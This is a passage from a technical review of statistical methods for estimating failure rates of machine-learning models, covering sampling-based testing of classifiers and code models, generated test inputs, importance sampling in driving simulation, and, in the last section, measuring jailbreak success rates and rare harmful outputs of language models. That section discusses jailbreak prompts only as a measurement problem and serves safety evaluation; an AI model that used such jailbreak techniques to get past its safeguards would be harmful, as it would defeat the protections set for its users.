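The results with LSA were similar. On the two networks, SUPS found 32.7 and 31.9 errors of at least 12.5 degrees in 200 labels, while random sampling found 17.7 and 9.8. SSRS, SUPS and RHC-S were also the three best estimators with this score, ahead of random sampling. DeepEST's median estimation error was 3.2% on one network and 3.9% on the other, compared with 0.4% for the best method on each.

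Guerriero and colleagues also tried two scores from autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input and tend to reproduce unfamiliar images badly. With these scores, SUPS found only one or two more large errors than random sampling, and random sampling was again among the three best estimators by RMSE.

### A language model that classifies film reviews

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (2025), Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues applied all of these methods except CES to DistilBERT, a small language model used here to label film reviews as positive or negative. They used pools of 1,821, 3,000 and 50,000 reviews, on which the model's accuracy was between 89% and 92%. The risk scores were confidence and entropy, which is highest when the model assigns both answers equal probability.

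Random sampling and GBS were again among the best estimators. SSRS, which had done very well in *DeepSample*, was the worst. It allocates tests according to the spread of the scores, which may have left very few tests for inputs where the model's confidence was high.

The failure counts on the smallest pool suggest that this happened. With confidence as the score, SSRS found an average of 70.0 failures in 200 labels, with a standard deviation of 0.8 over 30 runs. Such a small spread makes sense if SSRS labelled every input in the uncertain groups in every run. The pool contains 141 failures, so about half were in groups that SSRS barely tested.

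SSRS found 74.6 failures with 800 labels, only 4.6 more than with 200. Labeling another 600 inputs chosen at random from the rest of the pool should have found about 26 more. The program may have assigned the small groups more tests than they had inputs and not moved the surplus to other groups. If so, SSRS used far fewer than 800 labels.

DeepEST's counts on the same pool are what one would expect if it had used up its flagged region within the first 200 labels. It found 35.9 failures with those labels, and 600 further random draws would bring the total to about 74.8. The reported total at 800 labels is 74.7. The flagged region therefore contained at most about 36 of the 141 failures, so roughly three-quarters of DistilBERT's failures were confident mispredictions.

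SUPS had the highest reported failure counts on this pool, 85.3 with 200 labels and 350.5 with 800. SUPS can draw the same failure several times, and Asgari and colleagues evidently counted every draw, since the pool has only 141 failures. Even if all 141 were equally likely to be drawn, 85 failing draws would include only about 64 different failures on average. SSRS, which does not repeat inputs, found more than that.

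Apart from the repeats, RHC-S should find about as many failures as SUPS, as it did in *DeepSample*. In 200 labels from the smallest pool, RHC-S found 13.3 failures using confidence, fewer than random sampling's 16.7, but 49.8 using entropy. One would expect the low figure if the program had drawn inputs in proportion to confidence instead of one minus confidence. 2-UPS had a similar problem with entropy, finding 3.5 failures compared with random sampling's 16.1.

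With confidence as the score, 2-UPS had the lowest RMSE of any method on this pool. But it found only 16.6 failures, the same as random sampling, so its good estimate is not evidence in favour of seeking failures.

### Seventeen code models

In the 2026 comparison, Asgari and colleagues tested 13 methods with seven risk scores on 17 models that classify source code. Three models predict whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), using a pool of 415,416 pairs. Five detect security vulnerabilities in a pool of 2,732 functions. Nine identify technical debt, meaning code that developers have marked as needing later repair, in a pool of 1,255 snippets.

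The next table shows results for 200 labels, with ranges covering the seven scores. The last column gives the theoretical limit on DeepEST's typical error, averaged over the models in each task.

| Task | Failures: random | Failures: DeepEST | Error: random | Error: DeepEST | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 40.6 | 63–88 | 2.5 points | 4.9–5.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Technical debt | 79.8 | 84–119 | 3.4 points | 4.9–8.8 points | 9.4 points |
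| Vulnerabilities | 77.0 | 71–95 | 3.4 points | 8.4–9.6 points | 9.3 points |

Most of the errors are close to the ceiling, and the one value above it, 9.6, is within the noise of 30 runs. All are much smaller than the 22.68-point error that Zhang and colleagues reported for DeepEST, which appears to come from an uncorrected pass rate.

On vulnerabilities, DeepEST with confidence found 94.8 failures and had an error of 8.5 points. Both figures could arise if the flagged region contained 10% of the pool and half of its inputs failed, compared with 38% of the whole pool. DeepEST should then find about 95 failures and have a typical error of about 8.6 points. The flagged region would contain only 13% of all failures, far below the share DeepEST needs to beat random sampling. The tester would find 18 extra failures but get an estimate no better than one from 32 random labels.

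### Stratified methods with better estimates

The best estimates came from two stratified methods that survey statisticians and computer scientists had not previously used for this purpose. KCenterHT chooses a set of scores as centres, each time adding the score furthest from the existing centres. It then groups every input with its nearest centre and samples at random within each group. D²Strat does the same but chooses each new centre at random, with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing one.

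Both methods found almost the same number of failures as random sampling, so they seem to allocate tests roughly in proportion to group size. In the running example, proportional allocation lowered the standard error from 1.54 to 1.30 points.

The gains for code models were similar in size. On clones, KCenterHT had an error of 1.9 to 2.3 points, compared with 2.5 for random sampling. On technical debt, its error was 2.1 to 3.0 points, compared with 3.4, but part of that difference arose because Asgari and colleagues allowed repeats in the random samples and not in the stratified ones. Without repeats, random sampling from the pool of 1,255 would have had an error of about 3.1 points. On vulnerabilities, random sampling has an error of about 3.3 points after the same adjustment, compared with 2.8 to 3.3 for KCenterHT and 3.1 to 3.4 for D²Strat, so the advantage there is small.

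Monte Carlo Upper Confidence Bound (MCUCB) was the most promising method for a tester who wants to find failures as well as estimate accuracy. It favors groups with a high failure rate so far, but adds an allowance for uncertainty, so a group with few tests can still get more. On technical debt, using DSA, MCUCB found 126.2 failures with an error of 4.0 points, while DeepEST found 119.3 with an error of 8.3 points. On clones, also using DSA, MCUCB found 62.0 failures, about 50% more than random sampling, and its error was 2.7 points, compared with 2.5 for random sampling. It did less well on vulnerabilities, where it found at most five more failures than random sampling and had errors of 4.1 to 4.3 points.

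### Results that sampling theory rules out

RHC-S and SUPS draw tests with the same relative probabilities, but RHC-S avoids repeats. In 1962, Rao, Hartley and Cochran showed that their method has a smaller variance than sampling with replacement. With groups of equal size, its variance is (N − n)/(N − 1) times that of SUPS. For 200 tests from the clone pool, this factor is 0.9995, so the two methods should have practically the same error.

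In the 2026 comparison, RHC-S had an error of 9.1 points on the clones task with confidence as the score, while SUPS had an error of 2.6 points. RHC-S had the larger error in all 21 combinations of task and score, usually at least three times that of SUPS. Noise cannot explain a gap this large and consistent in direction.

The failure counts for RHC-S and SUPS don't match either. On clones, RHC-S found 83.4 failures and SUPS found 44.5. On technical debt, the counts for RHC-S are almost identical to those for DeepEST, differing by no more than about 0.3 for any of the seven scores. With DSA, for example, RHC-S found 119.0, DeepEST 119.3 and SUPS 88.7. The program for RHC-S may therefore have been choosing tests in much the same way as DeepEST. The paper's description of RHC-S also leaves out the random groups that define the method.

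Another contradiction involves two methods from survey statistics. PPS-systematic sampling lines up the inputs, gives each a length proportional to its score, and selects those at regular intervals along the line. Pivotal sampling repeatedly takes two inputs and shifts selection probability from one to the other until one of them is definitely in or out of the sample. Asgari and colleagues gave both methods the same inclusion probabilities. The expected number of failures found is the sum of these probabilities over all failures in the pool, so the two methods must find the same number on average.

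On the vulnerability task, with confidence as the score, PPS-systematic sampling found 89.5 failures, random sampling found 77.0 and pivotal sampling found 59.7. For all seven scores on this task, pivotal sampling found fewer failures than random sampling when PPS-systematic sampling found more, and more when it found fewer. It looks as if the pivotal program favoured inputs with low scores, which could happen if it kept the wrong input from each pair. Its weights would then correct for a preference for high-scoring inputs that the sample didn't have. Its error was 28.4 points.

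These two errors matter for anyone choosing a method, because Asgari and colleagues rank RHC-S and pivotal sampling last for estimation. The experiments are not good evidence that either method is that bad.

The good result for SUPS is doubtful too. Hartley and Rao (1962) showed in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement* that PPS-systematic sampling has a smaller variance than sampling with replacement in proportion to the same scores, which is the method SUPS uses. Their theory is approximate, but PPS-systematic sampling had a larger error than SUPS in 20 of the 21 combinations. It also found more failures, for example 59.7 against 44.5 on clones with confidence, though the two methods should find nearly the same number on average. SUPS may have used a flatter version of the scores. A tester who really draws in proportion to one minus the confidence might therefore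 get errors closer to those of PPS-systematic sampling, which were 4.8 points on clones and 7.5 on vulnerabilities.

### One very large spike

On clones, PPS-systematic sampling had an average error of 34.9 points with DeepGini and 4.8 points with confidence. This strange result probably does not come from a programming error. The 34.9-point figure is an average over three models, and the reported spread implies that one of them had an RMSE of about 100 points while the other two had about 2.

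A single run could have caused this. If one estimate out of 30 is wrong by 550 points and the rest are nearly right, the RMSE is 550/√30, or about 100 points. Inputs in this pool have an average inclusion probability of about 1 in 2,000. A failure with a score about 1,100 times lower than average would shift the estimate by 550 points if the tester drew it.

Asgari and colleagues also tested the same sampling plan with the Hájek estimator, which can never give a failure rate above 100%. With DeepGini on clones, the estimator's error was 6.3 points. Across all 21 combinations, each of the two estimators had the lower error in ten, and they tied in one. This is consistent with the theoretical result that neither estimator is better in general.

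### Differences between programs

The public code shows how easily such discrepancies can arise. The GitHub user leanerr published the package for the 2025 experiments under the paper's title. It implements DeepEST, SUPS and RHC-S in Java and the other methods in Python. Each program has to set the direction of the risk scores correctly, and a mistake in one would not show up in the others. For *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues wrote their own samplers in Java but took CES and random sampling from earlier code by Li, Cao and colleagues.

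Asgari and colleagues ran all their 2026 experiments through a single pipeline to reduce this risk, and they warn that undetected defects may remain. A simple test, which pivotal sampling would have failed, would catch many of them. Before running any experiment, the programmer can add up the inclusion probabilities of the known failures in a benchmark pool and compare the total with the average number of failures the program finds.

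### The noise in 30 repetitions

If a method's errors are normally distributed, an RMSE calculated from 30 runs has a standard error of about 13% of its value. Averaging over several models reduces this noise, while occasional very large errors increase it.

The 2026 results happen to include a check on the size of the noise. Two of the seven scores are confidence and margin, which is the gap between the two highest class probabilities. With two classes, a confidence of C gives a margin of 2C − 1. This makes 1 − margin equal to 2(1 − C), twice the value of 1 − confidence, so the two scores lead to the same selection probabilities. Clone detection has two classes, so any difference between its results for the two scores should be due to chance.

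| Method, clone detection | Error with confidence | Error with margin |
|---|---|---|
| KCenterHT | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |
| D²Strat | 2.4 points | 2.2 points |
| SUPS | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| DeepEST | 5.6 points | 4.9 points |

KCenterHT looks clearly better than SUPS when the methods use confidence, but the two are level when they use margin. So differences of a few tenths of a point in these experiments are not a good reason to prefer one method. The gap between DeepEST and the others is far too large to be this kind of noise.

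Asgari and colleagues describe their table entries as medians with interquartile ranges, but the numbers fit means and standard deviations better. On clones, the theoretical errors of random sampling are 0.7, 3.0 and 3.4 points for the three models. The reported value is 2.5, which is closer to their mean of 2.4 than to their median of 3.0. Means are also more useful to the reader here, because a median would have hidden the spike with DeepGini.

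KCenterHT and D²Strat come out ahead of all the other methods in the significance tests, which use ranks. Ranks show how consistently one method beats another but not by how much. The tests also treat each combination of model, task and budget as a separate case, although all the models in a task share one pool.

### Fixed pools and frequent failures

All three comparisons use benchmark pools with known labels, so the results show only how well a sample estimates accuracy on the pool it was drawn from. Asgari and colleagues note that real inputs may differ from the benchmark and that some labels in software datasets may be wrong.

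Most of the models also fail far too often for a developer to consider releasing them. Of the 17 code models, 16 get about a quarter or more of their inputs wrong. One vulnerability detector is 46% accurate on a yes-or-no question, which is worse than guessing. When failures are this common, random sampling already finds dozens of them in 200 labeled inputs, so a risk score helps less.

The exception is a clone detector with 99.0% accuracy, for which KCenterHT with confidence had an error of 0.5 points, compared with a theoretical 0.7 for random sampling. Random sampling would need roughly twice as many labels to reach the same error, though this estimate is based on a rounded error from only 30 runs. KCenterHT does not seek failures, so the tester should still expect to find only about two failures in 200 labels.

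## Tests that are generated instead of drawn from real use

The methods in the comparative experiments all select tests from a pool of existing inputs. A tester can also create new inputs, for example by altering an image until the network gets it wrong. This can reveal failures that no input in the pool would. But a created image was never in the pool, so it has no selection probability that the tester could use to weight the result.

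The raw failure count can't be used to estimate accuracy, because it depends on how the search works. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) ran five generators with no limit on effort. For each of two digit-recognition tasks, every generator produced 100 images that networks got wrong. The raw pass rate on these sets is zero because they contain only failures. It would be zero for networks with 99% and 60% accuracy alike, as long as the search eventually succeeded on both.

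### Invalid images and changed labels

A generated image also needs a correct label. Most generators slightly change an image with a known label and reuse that label, on the assumption that it still applies. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations make their changes inside a generative model, a network that turns lists of numbers into realistic images. DeepJanus redraws a digit as a set of curves and moves their control points.

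Riccio and Tonella checked the assumption with 220 human assessors, two for each image. All the digit images started as a 5. The table shows how many of the generated images the assessors recognised as digits, and how many of those they still read as a 5.

| Generator | Handwritten: valid | Handwritten: still a 5 | House numbers: valid | House numbers: still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
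| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

When Sinvad generated images of house numbers, only about 8% of the reported failures were real. In most of the others, the generator had turned the original 5 into a different digit, which the network may have read correctly.

Two automatic validity checks accepted all the house-number images Sinvad generated. The checks test whether an image resembles the training data, so a clear picture of a 1 passes even if it is labeled 5.

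Keeping only the failures makes wrong labels more common. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a generator that changed the label in only one of 300 randomly chosen images, but human assessors rejected 17.3% of the images that the tested network got wrong. The rate is higher among failures because a network that correctly classifies a changed image appears to fail. Suppose 100 of 10,000 generated images have changed class and the network classifies all of them correctly, while it fails on 2% of the other 9,900. The tester would count 298 failures, about a third of them false.

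The generator's settings also affect how many of its images people accept. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), assessors accepted 11 of 25 failure-revealing digits (44%) when the generator ran without restrictions. Keeping the generator closer to typical images raised the share to 80%. Some generated images have no clear answer, so *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) separately reports how often human evaluators were unsure.

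### Adding a model of use

Users may almost never encounter a failure, even if it is valid and has the right label. An operational profile is a probability model of the inputs a system will receive in use. Given a profile, the failure rate is the total probability of the inputs on which the network fails. The θ of earlier sections is the special case in which each of the N inputs in the pool has probability 1/N.

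Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that generators waste effort on failures that are very rare in use. They cite a study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would take 5,000 years of use to appear. They propose starting from inputs that are both common in use and likely to fail, then searching nearby for natural-looking failures. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built such a generator in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*. This kind of generator finds failures that are more worth repairing, but the number it finds is still not an estimate of accuracy. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) made the same point about earlier generators that take the input distribution into account, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System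 Assurance*.

To get an estimate, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells. They generate random tests within each cell to estimate its failure rate λᵢ, and use the profile to estimate the probability pᵢ that an input in use falls there. The overall failure rate is then

θ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₘλₘ

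For a handwritten-digit classifier, the average failure rate over the tested cells was 10.7%. Weighting the cells by the profile lowered the average to 3.7%, closer to the 2.35% error on ordinary test images. For a photograph classifier, weighting lowered the average only from 23.8% to 23.4%, while the error on ordinary test images was 8.5%. The tests include slightly altered images, which may be harder than real ones.

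The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each digit image to eight numbers and tested only the 170,000 most probable cells, which took about 20 hours at 0.43 seconds per cell.

The method also needs a correct label for every cell. If a cell contains no labelled data, Zhao and colleagues use the network's most common answer there as the label. A network that is wrong throughout such a cell would get a failure rate of zero there, so the method can miss confident mispredictions. This may explain an odd result on one of their artificial datasets, where the test error was 8.0% but the method's 97.5% upper limit on the failure rate was 0.83%. If the test points follow the profile, both numbers describe the same failure rate, and the limit is about ten times too low.

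The profile is uncertain, especially for a new system. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language-model agents, allows for a range of profiles instead of assuming one. Its method, the imprecise Dirichlet model, adds a few imaginary observations to the usage log and lets them fall in any category. Suppose 2 of 20 logged inputs belong to a risky category. With two imaginary observations, the category's expected share of use is between 2/22 and 4/22, or 9% to 18%. If the failure rate is 40% in this category and 1.1% elsewhere, as in the running example, the overall failure rate is between 4.6% and 8.2%.

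### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

A simulator avoids much of this difficulty. Its designers decide how to draw the random inputs, such as when other cars brake, so they know the probability of each test under the simulated conditions. The simulator also detects crashes, so nobody has to label them.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three tasks:

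- falsification, which looks for any failure
- most-likely failure analysis, which looks for the failure with the highest probability
- failure probability estimation, which adds up the probability of all failures

The answers can differ greatly. Suppose a simulated car crashes in one braking scenario that has a probability of 3 in 100,000, and in 200 lane-change scenarios that each have a probability of 1 in a million. Falsification could stop at any of these 201 scenarios. The braking scenario is the most likely failure, but it accounts for only 13% of the total crash probability of 23 in 100,000.

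Falsification methods tend to find the same failure repeatedly, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). It is easier to find failures while estimating their probability than to estimate that probability from a search for failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a method that estimates the failure probability and also finds individual failures, including the most likely one.

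### Likelihood-ratio weights

When the input distribution is known, a tester can make dangerous situations more common and then correct for the change. Each failure counts as

weight = probability of the test in normal use / probability of the test under the altered plan

This is the Hansen–Hurwitz weight 1/(Nπᵢ), with the probability in normal use in place of 1/N.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of 1,000 normal runs, and the tested car crashes in 2% of those runs and in no others. The true crash probability is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000. The tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half of 1,000 simulated runs and sees about 10 crashes. The raw crash rate is 1%, 500 times too high. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the weighted estimate is 10 × 0.002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000.

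The standard error is about 31% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need around 500,000 runs to match that precision, and 1,000 ordinary runs would contain no crash 98% of the time.

In a longer simulation, the weights from each moment multiply. If the tester raises the chance of hard braking from 0.001 to 0.5 at two separate moments and the car brakes hard both times, the run's weight is 0.002², or 0.000004. Over hundreds of moments, the weights can become so uneven that a few runs determine most of the estimate. Altering as few moments as possible reduces this problem.

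### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues used one failure predictor both to search for failures and to estimate their probability. They tested agents (programs trained by trial and error) that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human figure standing. A typical version of the standing agent fell only once in 110,000 runs, far too rarely for a predictor to learn from its falls. They therefore trained the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which had failed more often.

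They searched for failures by drawing a batch of random starting conditions, running the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeating this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure probability, they accepted each random starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure, then weighted the results. This acceptance rule is optimal if the predictions are right.

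The table shows the median number of runs needed to find one failure and the number needed for an estimate that is within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time.

| Task | Search: random | Search: predictor | Estimate: random | Estimate: predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For driving, the predictor made the search about 200 times faster but estimation only about 14 times faster. For standing, it made the search over 3,000 times faster and estimation about 34 times faster. Uesato and colleagues explain that a search has to find only one failure, while efficient estimation requires sampling from all of them.

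The predictor could rate a dangerous starting condition as safe, but Uesato and colleagues expect this to be uncommon because a predictor trained on weaker agents usually exaggerates the danger. They also suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using those results if they contain at least several failures.

The predictor also helped in choosing between agents. Among 50 versions of the standing agent, 36 never failed in the random tests, so those tests could not rank these 36. Choosing by the predictor-based estimates led to a version over three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing.

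### Crashes in simulated traffic

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied likelihood-ratio weights to much more complicated traffic. They built a model of normal traffic from recorded driving and trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous. At any moment, the network changes the behaviour of only the most critical car, and the others drive normally. In training, they discarded the moments with no danger nearby, which made up 99.8% of the time steps in their basic two-lane test.

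In that test, the driving system crashed in 0.32% of the altered runs, compared with 0.000016% of the normal ones. The raw crash rate was therefore about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. An estimate with a margin of 30% needed an average of 91,000 altered runs, against 190 million normal ones.

The agreement is a rough check, because even 234 million normal runs contained only about 37 crashes. The crash rate from normal traffic therefore has a standard error of about 16%, and the rates for individual types of crash are less certain.

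Another version of the method learned from traffic that its own current policy generated. Its raw crash rate rose steadily during training, but its weighted estimate was too low, possibly because the policy had concentrated on some kinds of crash and almost stopped producing others.

Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the 30% margin after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With normal traffic, each track would have required more than 20 million tests. The estimates cover only the conditions in the simulator, mainly road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and they depend on how well the traffic model matches real driving. The tester also calculates the margin from the crashes in the sample, so the margin can be too small if the sample lacks a whole type of crash.

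### Missed failure modes

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this problem can make an estimate look precise when it is far too low. In their theorem, a system has one random input X, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails at both extremes of X, but the tester knows about only one.

Suppose the system fails if X is at least 4 or at most −4. Each case has a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000, so the failure probability is 6.3 in 100,000. The tester draws from a bell curve centred on 4 instead of 0, so about half the tests fail. The weight of a failure at x is e^(8 − 4x), or 0.0003 at x = 4.

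After 10,000 tests, the estimate will be close to 3.2 in 100,000, half the true value, with a standard error of only 2% of the estimate. The estimator is still unbiased, but failures below −4 are an extreme version of a confident misprediction, because the chance of drawing a value in that range is less than one in a quadrillion and a failure at −4 would have a weight of about 26 billion.

Arief and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with two inputs and two failure modes. A standard method that found only one mode gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its apparent relative error was mostly under 5%. Another common method, which repeatedly copies the runs closest to failure, gave estimates 30–40% too low.

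They calculate an upper limit on the failure probability instead of estimating it directly. They use a first batch of tests to draw a boundary that is certain to enclose every failure, though it may also enclose some passes, and then estimate the probability of the enclosed region. The guarantee requires that making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. This may be roughly true when a car ahead brakes harder, but it isn't true of image pixels. In a simulation of one car following another, they calculated that 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, would be enough to check a crash rate of 1 in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for ordinary simulation. In a follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), the upper limits also held in an example with infinitely many equally likely failure modes.

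Missing a failure mode does little harm to an estimate of failure probability if the mode is improbable enough. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) measures this in an example with handwritten digits. The failure modes outside the top ten accounted for 8.1% of the failure probability, and this fell to 3.6% as failures became rarer. The second most important mode alone accounted for 11–13%, and a tester who had missed it would not know how much of the failure probability the estimate left out.

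### Language models

Safety testers often try to write prompts, called jailbreaks, that make a language model break its rules. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates between models or attacks are invalid because the rates measure different things.

If each prompt in a test gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, trying each prompt once would give an attack success rate of about 1%. Trying each one 100 times and counting any harmful answer as a success would give about 63%. Neither figure is the failure rate in deployment, which also depends on how often users send such prompts.

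A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety for similar reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that the results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get and how many attempts they make. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines which gaps in such evidence more data can close. More attempts would not make testers' prompts more like those of ordinary users.

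Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the chance that each prompt produces a bad answer, even if no bad answer appears in the test. They extrapolate from the prompts with the highest chances to a larger number of prompts. They model the negative logarithm of the highest chance as shrinking by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

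Suppose the highest chance of a bad answer to any one prompt is about 1 in a million among 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 prompts. Using ten times as many prompts has halved the logarithm, which is the same as taking the square root of the chance. If this pattern continues, the highest chance will be about 3% among 10,000 prompts and about 18% among 100,000. A test with 1,000 prompts could easily have produced no bad answers.

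Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts were too low 72% of the time. Each forecast relies on only the ten riskiest prompts, so it can change a lot from one test set to another.

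The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. In this experiment, another language model wrote all the prompts, so the results show that the extrapolation works for that model's prompts, but not how often real users would get a dangerous answer.

For a single fixed prompt, answers can be weighted by their likelihood ratios because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from a second model that is more likely to produce harmful ones. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in a billion under the tested model and 1 in 100,000 under the second model, it gets a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate can still be too low, because the second model may almost never produce some kinds of harmful answer.

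Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They start many answers with the tested model and regularly shift effort towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to turn harmful. In weighted ensemble methods, copies of an unfinished answer share its original weight, so copying doesn't inflate the estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers rare failures across many inputs instead of one prompt. Text is hard to search because it changes in whole words or characters, so the method searches the model's internal activations, which vary continuously. It estimates how much of the probability lies in the region that leads to failure.
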